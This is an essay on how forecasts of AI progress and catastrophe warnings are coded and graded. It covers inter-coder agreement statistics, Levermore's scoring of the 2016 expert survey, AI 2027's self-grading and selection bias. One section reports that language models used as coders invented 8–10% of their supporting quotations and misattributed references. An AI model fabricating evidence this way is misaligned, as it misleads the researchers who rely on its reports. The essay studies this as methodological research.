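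When Armstrong released the data, he included a version without his dates. He asked readers to settle on criteria in advance, code the dates themselves and report whether their values were similar to his. That would be a good test of how much the dates depend on the coder. The AI Impacts dates can't be used for this test, because both the coder and the rule were different.

### Coding a warning about risk

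Coding a warning takes more decisions than coding a timeline. Suppose a researcher says in an interview in March 2026, "If companies keep scaling up these systems, we may well lose control of them within twenty years." A coder has to make four decisions about this statement.

| Part | Words | Possible readings | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | "we … lose control of them" | A company temporarily can't stop one of its systems; people permanently lose the ability to correct or shut down the most capable systems; governments can't keep up with the technology | Permanent loss, if the rest of the interview supports it; otherwise "unclear" |
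| Date | "within twenty years" | By March 2046; around 2036 | By March 2046 |
| Probability | "may well" | More likely than not; a serious possibility below 50% | No number; keep the words |
| Condition | "If companies keep scaling up" | A real condition; a loose way of saying "as things are going" | Keep the condition |

The readings in the table combine into 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 different claims.

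The choice of event matters most. If "lose control" means a temporary failure to stop a system, one incident at one company could make the warning true. Permanent loss of control over the most capable systems would be a catastrophe, and probably much rarer. Neither is the same as extinction, so a coder who enters "human extinction" has added something the speaker didn't say. But if the interviewer's question was about extinction, the answer probably was too, and the coder should store the question with the quotation.

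AI Impacts' rule would record no year for the quotation, even though "within" sets a limit. The rule records only dates by which the speaker treats the event as either more likely than not or less likely than not, and "may well" doesn't clearly express either. A dataset of risk warnings needs a separate column for deadlines stated in weaker words.

"May well" is stronger than "may" and weaker than "probably will", but the coder can only guess what probability the speaker had in mind, and the guess affects the score. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast coded as 60% gets a Brier score of 0.36 and one coded as 20% gets 0.04, where lower is better. If a study needs numbers, its authors should fix a range for each phrase before coding starts and label the numbers as their own. Otherwise a speaker may end up with a good or bad track record based on probabilities they never gave.

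This warning describes a dated scenario that depends on a condition. If companies stopped scaling up in 2030 and nothing went wrong by 2046, a coder who had left out the "if" would record the warning as a failed prediction, even though it was never tested.

Speakers also leave out conditions. Armstrong and Sotala mention predictors who expect AI as soon as computers match some property of the brain, without showing that no new ideas are needed. They allow reviewers to write down such assumptions even if the predictor was unaware of them. Here a reviewer might add "and nobody finds much better safety methods". The speaker may well have meant that, but every added condition gives the speaker another excuse if the event doesn't happen. It is safer to list unstated assumptions in a separate column and grade the condition that the speaker stated.

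The coded claim might then be that, if companies continue to scale up their systems, people will have permanently lost the ability to correct or shut down the most capable ones by March 2046. The coder would record the probability only as "may well". Someone could check this claim, but it is much more definite than what the researcher said in the interview. If the researcher gave no reasons, the coder would record the method as expert authority.

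### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala marked each of the 95 timelines as expert or non-expert and reported that the two groups looked almost identical. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The two researchers took this as a strong hint that experts and amateurs arrive at their dates through similar psychological processes.

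AI Impacts noticed that the public spreadsheet doesn't record who is an expert. It has eight columns for the method behind a prediction, one for each of the paper's six methods plus "restatement" and "unclear". The "expert authority" column is marked for exactly 62 predictions, which leaves 33 unmarked. Sotala suggested that somebody must have read this column as a list of experts. He and Armstrong agreed that the finding was based on an error.

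An entry in that column seems to mean either that an expert offered a judgement without further reasons, or that a non-expert relied on what experts thought. The other 33 predictions come from amateurs and from experts who gave a model or an argument. Five people appear in both groups: the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Kurzweil. The supposed amateurs also included Ben Goertzel, Marcus Hutter and Kevin Warwick, who had all worked in AI. The supposed experts included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Brad Darrach, the journalist who reported Minsky's disputed forecast in Life.

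These ten names allow a rough estimate of the damage. Suppose that each accounts for one misplaced prediction, that the five people in both groups were experts, and that everything else was in the right place. Then eight of the 33 "non-experts" were really experts and two of the 62 "experts" were not. Mixing the groups in this way would shrink any true difference between them to

1 − 8/33 − 2/62 ≈ 0.73

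of its real size. That would weaken the comparison without ruining it. However, AI Impacts had not checked everyone's expertise. It counted about ten obviously dubious entries and described another 30 as dubious for other reasons, so the true loss could be much larger.

The sample was also too small to rule out a sizeable difference between experts and amateurs. Even if every label were correct and the predictions were a random sample, the five-point gap between 34% and 39% would have a margin of error of about 20 points.

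For the correction, Armstrong recalculated the results using four groups into which AI Impacts had sorted the predictors, as AI Impacts reports.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so the 13% for "others" is probably one prediction. Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse but still saw a clear tendency to predict AI in 10 to 25 years in every group except "others". This reading is generous for the AI researchers, since nearly as many of them put AI more than 75 years away. AI Impacts thought the groups looked fairly different.

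In the new figures, AGI researchers look more like futurists than like other AI researchers, so a comparison of experts with amateurs will depend heavily on how many of the experts are AGI researchers.

Several of the paper's conclusions don't need the misread column. Predictions of human-level AI still disagree enormously, with gaps of fifty years common. The test of the Maes-Garreau law still stands, and so does the argument from psychology that this is a task at which experts tend to do badly. The preference for dates about two decades away survives in a weaker form. The claim that experts' predictions look like amateurs' does not survive, but its opposite hasn't been shown either, because different predictions aren't necessarily more accurate ones. (The comparison with failed predictions is a matter of grading.)

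The paper accidentally compared predictions that rested on expert authority with predictions that didn't, and found them largely similar. AI Impacts doubts that this means much, because whether Kurzweil mentions hardware on a particular occasion, for example, hardly changes the date he gives.

The original finding is still cited. Sarma and colleagues quote it in their April 2026 review, in a passage on why nobody can assess the calibration of AGI forecasts. Neither the passage nor the chapter's references include the correction. Each of the four co-authors had independently reviewed every reference in the manuscript. Checking references can confirm that the quoted words are in the paper, which they are, but to find the mistake the co-authors would have had to look for later criticism or open the spreadsheet.

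### Measuring agreement between coders

A second coder would probably have exposed the misread column, because anyone who independently sorted the 95 predictors into experts and non-experts would have produced a different list. Comparing two coders' work also shows how much the codes depend on the coder.

Suppose two coders read the same 100 quotations and each marks as true or false the statement "this quotation contains a checkable prediction".

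| | Coder B: true | Coder B: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: true | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Coder A: false | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 70 of the 100, which sounds respectable. But each coder answers "true" 55% of the time. Two people who answered at random in those proportions would both say "true" in 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of cases and both say "false" in 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25%, so they would agree 50.5% of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa (κ) is the share of the remaining possible agreement that the coders achieved:

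κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, agreement at the level of chance gives 0, and anything worse than chance gives a negative value.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is rare. Suppose two coders judge whether each of 100 quotations gives a numerical probability of catastrophe. Both say no for 90 of them. They disagree about the other ten, and each says yes to five. Their raw agreement is 90%, even though they never both said yes to the same quotation. Chance alone would give 90.5%, so kappa is about −0.05.

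Researchers often interpret kappa with Landis and Koch's scale, on which 0.39 is "fair". Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, objects that this scale comes from behavioural science and has no special authority in AI evaluation. He prefers the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's stricter thresholds for a similar coefficient, alpha, which require at least 0.8 for reliable conclusions and at least 0.667 for tentative ones. Alpha is about 0.40 for the first table above, so a study with that result shouldn't yet report what share of its quotations contain predictions. The coders should review their 30 disagreements, find the rule they read differently, rewrite it and try again on new quotations.

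Cohen's kappa is suitable only when the same two coders sort every item into unordered categories. Verbal probabilities are ordered, so they call for a weighted kappa, which treats confusing "possible" with "likely" as a smaller mistake than confusing "possible" with "almost certain". For predicted years, the usual choice is an intraclass correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers agree. With three or more coders, or with gaps in the data, Caban recommends Fleiss's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, depending on the design. None of these measures can be calculated for Armstrong's 95 dates, because he was the only person to apply his rules.

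High agreement between coders doesn't make a code valid. Two coders might agree perfectly on which predictions rest on expert authority, but that code would still be the wrong one for comparing experts with amateurs.

### Language models as coders

Double coding takes a lot of time. The *Marcus AI Claims Dataset* (2026), compiled by the GitHub user davegoldblatt, contains claims by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models. The summary *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* reports 2,218 testable claims from his Substack posts of 2022 to 2026. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 370 hours to code them once, though a language model could do it far faster.

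Before using the verdict in that title as a track record, a reader would need to know whether the testable claims were forecasts and whether they were coded correctly. "Today's chatbots make things up" is testable on the day someone writes it, and a writer can collect many correct claims of this kind without predicting anything. To check the coding, people would need to compare a random sample of the claims with the original posts. If reviewers checked 200 claims and found 20 coded wrongly, the estimated error rate for the whole set would be 10%, give or take four points, or about 130 to 310 wrong codes.

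There is some evidence on how well language models do this sort of work. For his August 2026 study, Caban coded 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents, then had three language models from different companies code the same papers. He and the models recorded which measure of agreement the researchers had used (if any), how they had arranged their raters, what kind of scale they had used, and whether the measure suited the design. Each model received the coding instructions and the full text of each paper, but not Caban's answers, and coded every paper five times.

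The models also had to quote the sentence that supported each answer. Caban then used a program to search the paper for each quotation. It found 85–89% of them, depending on the question, but 8–10% could not be found in the paper at all. An answer with an invented quotation may still be right, but the quotation is not evidence for it.

Agreement among the four coders, Caban and the three models, varied greatly with the question.

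| Question | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Which measure of agreement did the researchers report? | 0.834 |
| Did the measure suit the design? | 0.536 |
| What kind of scale did they use? | 0.525 |
| How did they arrange their raters? | 0.371 |

The models did well when the answer was printed in the paper and much worse when they had to interpret something. One model's agreement with Caban on the arrangement of raters was close to chance (0.029). The disagreements also affected the study's main result. Caban judged that 80% of the papers misused or omitted measures of agreement, while the four coders' figures ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%.

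Running a model again would not have revealed this. When asked which measure the researchers had used, the models gave the same answer across their five runs 95% to 100% of the time, yet one agreed with Caban at an alpha of only 0.75. Adding models doesn't necessarily help either. In a study by Gurram that Caban cites, a panel of three models reached a kappa of 0.432 when grading AI agents' work. A single small model reached 0.567, and two human graders agreed with each other at 0.835.

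These studies concern technical papers and the work of AI agents, so the figures may not apply to warnings about catastrophe. Caban's study also had only one human coder, and a model could agree with him and still be wrong. Still, the difference between finding an answer printed in the text and interpreting the text probably matters here too. Models should be fairly dependable at finding the year or percentage that a speaker gave. Deciding whether "lose control" means a temporary or a permanent failure is the kind of judgement on which they disagreed with each other and with Caban.

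Invented quotations are the easiest of these errors to catch. Sarma and colleagues found misattributed quotations and references to nonexistent papers in drafts that language models wrote for them, and corrected these errors by going back to the originals. A reviewer of risk statements can automate much of this checking by requiring a word-for-word quotation with every code and rejecting any code whose quotation a text search can't find in the source. A person still has to check whether each real quotation supports its code, preferably starting with the codes for event, probability and condition.

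## Grading past forecasts against what happened

A reviewer can grade a coded claim once its date has passed. The reviewer decides what the speaker claimed, finds out what happened, grades the claim on a chosen scale, and compares the result with what a simple rule would have scored. Most of the claims graded so far are about what AI systems can do or how fast the industry grows. The few about danger or misuse are the hardest to grade.

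### One survey question, step by step

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed 352 AI researchers, partly about 32 narrow tasks such as folding laundry. For each task, respondents estimated how many years it would take for AI to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being able to do it. Levermore (2023) graded the median answers six and a half years later. All 32 tasks measure AI's capabilities, and none involves harm.

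One task that experts forecast was writing Python code for algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list. Their median answers were a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten. Language models could write such code by 2023, but it is unclear whether they met the question's conditions. The system was supposed to receive only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists going through quicksort, whereas OpenAI's coding model Codex had been trained on open-source code, which includes quicksort.

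Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts thought the wording of the Python task ruled out language models. Levermore thought "given" referred to what the system receives when someone uses it, not what it saw in training. He pointed to the StarCraft task, which gives the AI a video of the screen but, he argued, surely doesn't forbid training on other material. Levermore marked the Python task as achieved, though Stein-Perlman still disagreed. They had a similar argument about sorting very long lists, but Stein-Perlman conceded that one because Levermore's example was not a language model.

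Both readings of "given" are reasonable, but nobody chose between them until the outcome was known. This allows hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. A grader who knows what happened may read it into a vague forecast that would have fitted other outcomes equally well, or dismiss a good forecast as obvious.

Deciding which tasks had become feasible also took judgement. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it in less than a year, whether or not any lab chose to. Levermore could see only what labs had published. He therefore allowed a year for the work and counted a task as feasible five and a half years after the survey if AI had publicly done it by February 2023. Under this rule, the video game Angry Birds counts as not yet feasible, although perhaps no lab had seriously tried it.

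Levermore graded each task true or false and used the Brier score, where lower is better. This required a probability for each task at five and a half years. The survey hadn't asked for one, so he rounded down to the last probability the researchers had given, which made the forecast for the Python task 10%.

### What the 2016 score is worth

By Levermore's count, AI had achieved ten of the tasks, and the researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. His table contains enough to repeat the calculation. The researchers gave 24 tasks a probability of 10% or less of being achieved within five and a half years, seven tasks 50%, and one, winning at poker, 90%. AI had achieved six of the 24, and had won at poker. The seven tasks at 50% each scored 0.25 whether or not AI had achieved them.

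(18 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 ≈ 0.21

A score needs a baseline, and Levermore supplied several:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The researchers' actual medians | 0.21 |
| Every date 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Every date 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| 50% for everything | 0.25 |
| Every date 1.5 times later | 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both) |
| Every date 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
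| The same forecasts, randomly reassigned among the tasks | 0.31 |
| Random probabilities from 0% to 100% | 0.33 |

He concluded that the researchers had done fairly well, and that the 0.31 was slight evidence that they knew which areas would advance fastest. But the 0.31 comes from a single random reassignment, and the average over all possible reassignments is about 0.27, so the comparison makes the researchers look better than it should. Between 5% and 11% of reassignments score at least as well as the researchers did, depending on how one rounds probabilities below 10%. This is weak evidence that they knew which tasks would come first.

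The list omits a harder baseline. Someone who knew nothing about the individual tasks and gave each of them 30% would have scored 0.215, practically the same as the researchers. Choosing 30% takes some hindsight, but giving every task 25% would still have scored 0.22. Rounding doesn't explain the result either, since reading the probabilities off straight lines between the survey's points also gives about 0.22. The researchers were about right on how many tasks AI would manage, but their answers about which ones did little to improve their score.

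The score also depends on a few verdicts. Levermore changed two after readers commented. He moved StarCraft from achieved to not achieved, because DeepMind's program had beaten most professionals but not the very best players. This didn't affect the score, since the forecast was 50%. He also decided that AI could now explain its moves in a game, which raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21 because the forecast was only 10%. Accepting Stein-Perlman's view of the Python task would have brought it back to 0.19. Levermore had marked the high-school essay as not achieved, but later thought that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released too late to count, would pass. Counting it would have given a score of 0.24, hardly better than forecasting 50% every time.

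Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same survey with the help of three judges. He compared the date by which the researchers gave each task a 50% chance of happening with the date it happened, and found that they had predicted six tasks too early and six too late. His verdicts differ from Levermore's only on the essay task, which he counted as achieved. Alexander had discussed the verdicts with Levermore, so the two gradings aren't independent and their agreement is less reassuring.

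The next survey raises a more serious doubt about the 2016 result. In the summer of 2022, Grace put the same questions to a new group of researchers, only about 6% of whom had taken the earlier survey. By Alexander's count, AI achieved nine tasks earlier than this group expected and none later. For eight of the nine, the researchers had given less than a 10% chance of success that early. AI had achieved some of the tasks before the survey even took place. A program beat professional poker players in 2019, yet the median answer for poker in 2022 was 2027. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, achieved five more tasks that the researchers had expected to be four to ten years away.

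Alexander suspects that respondents say AI is some reasonable-sounding number of years away, whatever year they are asked. The two surveys were six years apart, and the typical predicted date in the second was three years later than in the first. That is about halfway between keeping the same date and always giving the same number of years. Someone who always says "six years" will look prescient if asked six years before the event. If Alexander is right, the 2016 group may have been partly lucky.

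All these verdicts were made in early 2023, and several will now be out of date. For 15 of the 32 tasks, 2026 was the year by which experts gave AI a 50% chance of success, so a new grading could check far more of the forecasts.

### Forecasts for 2025

A more recent review has the advantage that its organisers wrote the questions to be graded. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked the public to forecast where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, analysed the answers of 421 people. Most of these forecasters were fairly junior, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to outdo human workers at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

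The table also includes the simplest baseline, a forecast that nothing would change. The starting values come from the survey, updated where possible to account for o3, a model OpenAI announced while forecasting was under way.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Error of forecast | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
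| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 47 points |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points | 48.1 points |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points | 16.7 points |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | $14.4bn | $25.7bn |
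| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |

The forecasters' predictions about capabilities were all more accurate than a prediction of no change, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified. They underestimated revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure was several months old. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Their predictions about public concern were less accurate than a prediction of no change.

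Even clear questions didn't have fully settled outcomes. After publishing its review, Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks.

Epoch AI also checked how often the outcome fell within people's 80% confidence ranges. For most questions, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained the outcome, but for revenue only 58% did. Everyone was forecasting the same seven numbers, so one surprise can make most forecasters wrong together, and the results don't amount to hundreds of separate tests of calibration.

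Four further questions come closer to harm. They asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for its models in four areas:

- In cybersecurity, the median forecast gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium, and the rating rose.
- In model autonomy (acting without human control), it gave 65% for the same rise, and the rating rose.
- In chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it gave 30% for a rise from medium to high, and the rating rose.
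- In persuasion, it gave 40%, but OpenAI removed the category, so nobody could grade the forecast.

The three gradable forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to every question, though three questions are too few to tell us much. The results also don't show whether anyone was harmed, because a higher rating records only a company's judgement that its model could help someone do harm, or that it can no longer rule this out. Some forecasters considered OpenAI's incentive to keep its ratings low, so they were predicting the company's behaviour as well as the danger.

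### Kurzweil and his volunteer graders

Forecasters who grade their own predictions know what they meant, but they also want to have been right. Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009 and 2019 in some detail, and he has claimed successes that others dispute. Stuart Armstrong had volunteers grade Kurzweil's predictions instead.

*Assessing Kurzweil* describes how Armstrong broke Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Eighteen people volunteered to grade them, through the forum Less Wrong and a Reddit group on futurology, and nine did the work. Each received the statements in a different random order, so that graders weren't always most tired when they reached statements from late in the book. The verdicts were split roughly evenly between right and wrong, which Armstrong thought was pretty good for forecasts ten years ahead.

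The 2019 predictions did much worse. This time Armstrong used 105 statements, and 34 of 46 volunteers returned grades. He asked them to judge the world as it was in 2019, not the possibly temporary situation when they were grading. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the totals on his five-point scale:

| Verdict | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
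| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

Kurzweil's failed forecasts include phone calls with three-dimensional images so realistic that the caller seems to be in the room, and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. Forecasts like these concern technology and daily life, so they provide little evidence of how well he judges danger.

Kurzweil's success rate is 12% if only "true" counts, 24% if "weakly true" also counts, and 26% if undecided cases are then excluded. The grading scale matters more when a record has many partial successes. The State of AI Report, an annual review that publishes about ten predictions each year and grades them itself the next, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts. It reports a success rate of 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Full credit for partial hits would raise the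 rate to 67%.

A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggests how a forecaster and an outside grader could disagree so much without either being dishonest. If Kurzweil expressed a prediction badly, graders may be judging a claim he never meant to make, and since most random claims about the future are false, such mistakes lower his score. Readers will also disagree about a vague prediction, because only the charitable ones will call it basically true.

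Breaking a book into separate statements makes its predictions harder to grade, because a statement can lose the context it depends on. One volunteer for *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* was baffled by statement 85, which says that "the issue is complicated" by how much of most jobs consists of learning, because the issue itself was in a different statement. A low grade for statement 85 would reflect how the book was split up more than how accurate Kurzweil was.

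Volunteers recruited from two online forums aren't a neutral jury, but with several of them a reader can at least see where they disagree.

### "65% of the pace"

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its writers include Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, and Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster. Kokotajlo had also been one of the volunteers who graded Kurzweil's predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and concluded that measurable progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

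The 65% figure measures pace, not the share of predictions that came true. The score for each of the 15 numerical predictions is an estimate of how fast the real quantity moved compared with the scenario, where 1 means exactly on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025, and the scenario had leading companies worth $500 billion by June. OpenAI reached that figure in October, so a change that was predicted to take about two months took about six. On a simple calculation, that is a third of the predicted pace.

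Lifland and Kokotajlo then grouped the predictions by subject and averaged across the groups, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the kind of average. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figures because seven of the 15 are about computing power, which they consider less informative than direct signs of capability. Their reason is sensible, and the choice made their own forecast look worse, but they made it while grading, and it affects the forecast they draw from the result. At 65% of the scenario's pace, its final year, 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, compared with about spring 2027 to summer 2028 at 84%.

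Establishing exactly what the forecasters had predicted was also difficult. One prediction concerned the length of coding task that AI can complete with 80% reliability. Progress was 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but 0.66 times when compared with the curve the forecasters published, which contained an error. A strict grader would use the published curve, but someone checking whether the underlying reasoning was sound would use the corrected one.

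The lowest grade, 17%, has a similar problem. It is for AI 2027's prediction of how much AI would speed up AI research, known as "uplift", and it combines an error about the starting uplift with an error about its later growth. After publication, the evaluation group METR ran an experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, and the forecasters lowered their estimate of the starting uplift. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 is about the same as their original estimate for early 2025. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of them wrote that the score mostly reflects this lower starting point, not slow growth since then.

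For the predictions without numbers, the pair commented on the scenario passage by passage and judged most of it to be on pace. Some of the grading is lenient. They counted a passage about autonomous coding agents as right in spirit, although it described people using the agents through workplace chat programs, which people seldom did. They also admitted that a passage about how companies train models was already true when they wrote it. A correct prediction like that gets no credit when scored against a baseline of "no change".

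One of the two verdicts about harm concerns the scenario's prediction that by late 2025 an AI could substantially help terrorists design a biological weapon. Lifland and Kokotajlo called this on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their safety classifications. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stricter protection, and that OpenAI had described what it expected from future models. The reader also saw much less evidence that AI helps novices with laboratory work, or experts with the hardest steps. The objection is a good one, because the companies' precautions are weak evidence of what terrorists could do.

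The scenario also predicted that ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Lifland and Kokotajlo listed this as a possible counterexample, but they were unsure because their prediction excluded behaviour that users had deliberately prompted, and Grok's was only partly prompted. Claims about whether a model has the right goals are even harder to grade. A commenter on the Less Wrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that nobody can grade "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong.

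The AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in its forecast update for the second quarter of 2026 and put progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace. This figure may be higher than the earlier one because AI sped up, but the project had also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. One of the dropped benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario had expected 85% by mid-2025 and the best model reached 74.5%. Comparing the two figures properly would require the same predictions in both gradings.

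The biggest miss this time was public interest in AI. The forecasters wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey question to measure it, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year earlier. They may be right, but people rarely look for a better measure when the first one supports their prediction. They also acknowledged some clear misses. The scenario had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which did not appear to have happened, and it predicted stronger security at American companies than they actually had.

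### Which predictions get graded

Even if a grader judges every forecast fairly, the result can mislead if the forecasts were selected by how they turned out. Keenable's page of missed deadlines, for example, leaves out anything Eliezer Yudkowsky got right. An admirer could list only his successes, and every verdict on both lists might be correct. A fair record needs all his forecasts, or a sample chosen without looking at the outcomes. The State of AI Report does better because it grades every prediction it publishes.

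Grading forecasts before they come due can bias the results. *Situational Awareness* (2026) grades a 2024 essay of the same name, which predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The three on-track predictions could still fail, so it would be premature to count them as hits. The scorecard also lists in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which is a useful precaution against hindsight.

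Early grading can also favor predictions that something will happen over predictions that it won't. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster scored ten of his predictions for the year five months before it ended. He had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. At first he thought this had clearly failed, but on inspection he found the case more ambiguous. Before the deadline, a prediction can be settled only if the event happens, which makes a "will" prediction right and a "won't" prediction wrong. Anyone who grades early and counts only settled cases will therefore find that all the "will" predictions succeeded and all the "won't" predictions failed.

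In Alexander's count of six early and six late, 21 of the 32 tasks could count as early but not as late, because their 50% dates were still to come in 2023. Levermore's method avoids this problem by using the probability for every task at a single date, including tasks that the researchers expected much later.

The same bias undermines a finding in Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper. Of the 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, 15 had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala plotted the number of years between when each failed prediction was made and the date it gave, and saw an "uncanny similarity" to the rest. They inferred that newer predictions may well contain the same errors as the failed ones.

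But by 2012 a prediction could have failed only if its date had passed. A forecast made in 1960 could have failed if it looked up to 52 years ahead, while one made in 2000 could have failed only if it looked 12 years ahead or less. To see how strongly this affects the sample, suppose that in each of the years 1960, 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000, six people predicted human-level AI, one 10 years ahead, one 20, and so on up to 60.

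| Years ahead | Predictions made | Failed by 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 5 | 4 |
| 30 | 5 | 3 |
| 40 | 5 | 2 |
| 50 | 5 | 1 |
| 60 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 15 |

These forecasters don't favour any particular time horizon, and on average they look 35 years ahead. The 15 predictions that failed looked 23 years ahead on average, and the 15 still open look 47. A reviewer who studied only the failures would conclude that people who get AI wrong tend to place it about two decades away, but the failures have shorter horizons only because shorter predictions come due sooner.

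The real failures should therefore have shorter time horizons than the full set of predictions from their own time. If they still resemble recent predictions, the two generations may differ, with earlier forecasters as a whole looking further ahead than recent ones. There are also no successful predictions to compare with the failures, because nobody had built human-level AI by 2012 and so every prediction that had come due had failed. Recent predictions may well share the faults of the old ones, but this comparison can't show that they do.

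A survey offers some protection against a biased sample of predictions, because it records cautious answers along with bold ones. Donald Michie's 1972 survey of computer scientists is three decades earlier than any other known survey on human-level AI, according to *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015). The 27% who expected human-level AI within twenty years had been proved wrong by 1992, but the 42% who expected it to take more than fifty years could not be proved right until 2022. A reviewer collecting failed predictions in 2012 would have found the first group and missed the larger second group.

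Any warnings of catastrophe that had failed by 2026 must have had early deadlines, so they come disproportionately from the people who expected disaster soonest. Someone who gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2100 can't appear on a list of failed forecasts until then. To judge a group's record, a reviewer should start with every prediction its members made in a given year and report how many came true, how many failed and how many are still open.

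## Whether short-run accuracy says anything about long-run risk estimates

Nobody can grade an estimate of extinction by 2100, but many of the people who make such estimates have also made short-run forecasts that can now be graded. If one forecaster was right about the language models of 2024 and another was badly wrong, most readers would put more trust in the accurate one's view of the end of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its 2022 tournament partly to find out whether short-run accuracy is a good reason to trust someone's long-run estimates.

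### What the inference assumes

Short-run accuracy can help people judge long-run risk estimates only if it reflects lasting skill rather than luck. That skill must also carry over from subjects with known outcomes, such as test scores and energy prices, to AI risk, where the outcomes are not yet known, and from short-run forecasts to much longer ones. Accurate forecasters must also give different risk estimates from inaccurate ones. Otherwise, knowing who is accurate won't help anyone choose between the estimates.

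There is good evidence that forecasting skill lasts over short spans. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. That eight-month advantage is impressive, but the tournament's forecasts for 2100 cover a period about 95 times as long as 300 days.

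There is less evidence on whether accuracy carries over from one subject to another. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-range questions about geopolitics and economics, and Hadshar notes that little evidence shows their accuracy extends to technical fields like AI. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the research, found surprisingly few studies comparing the two groups. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well.

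Accuracy seems to carry over better for combined forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened in all 12 domains, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The forecasts looked ahead from hours to years, so even the longest provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2100.

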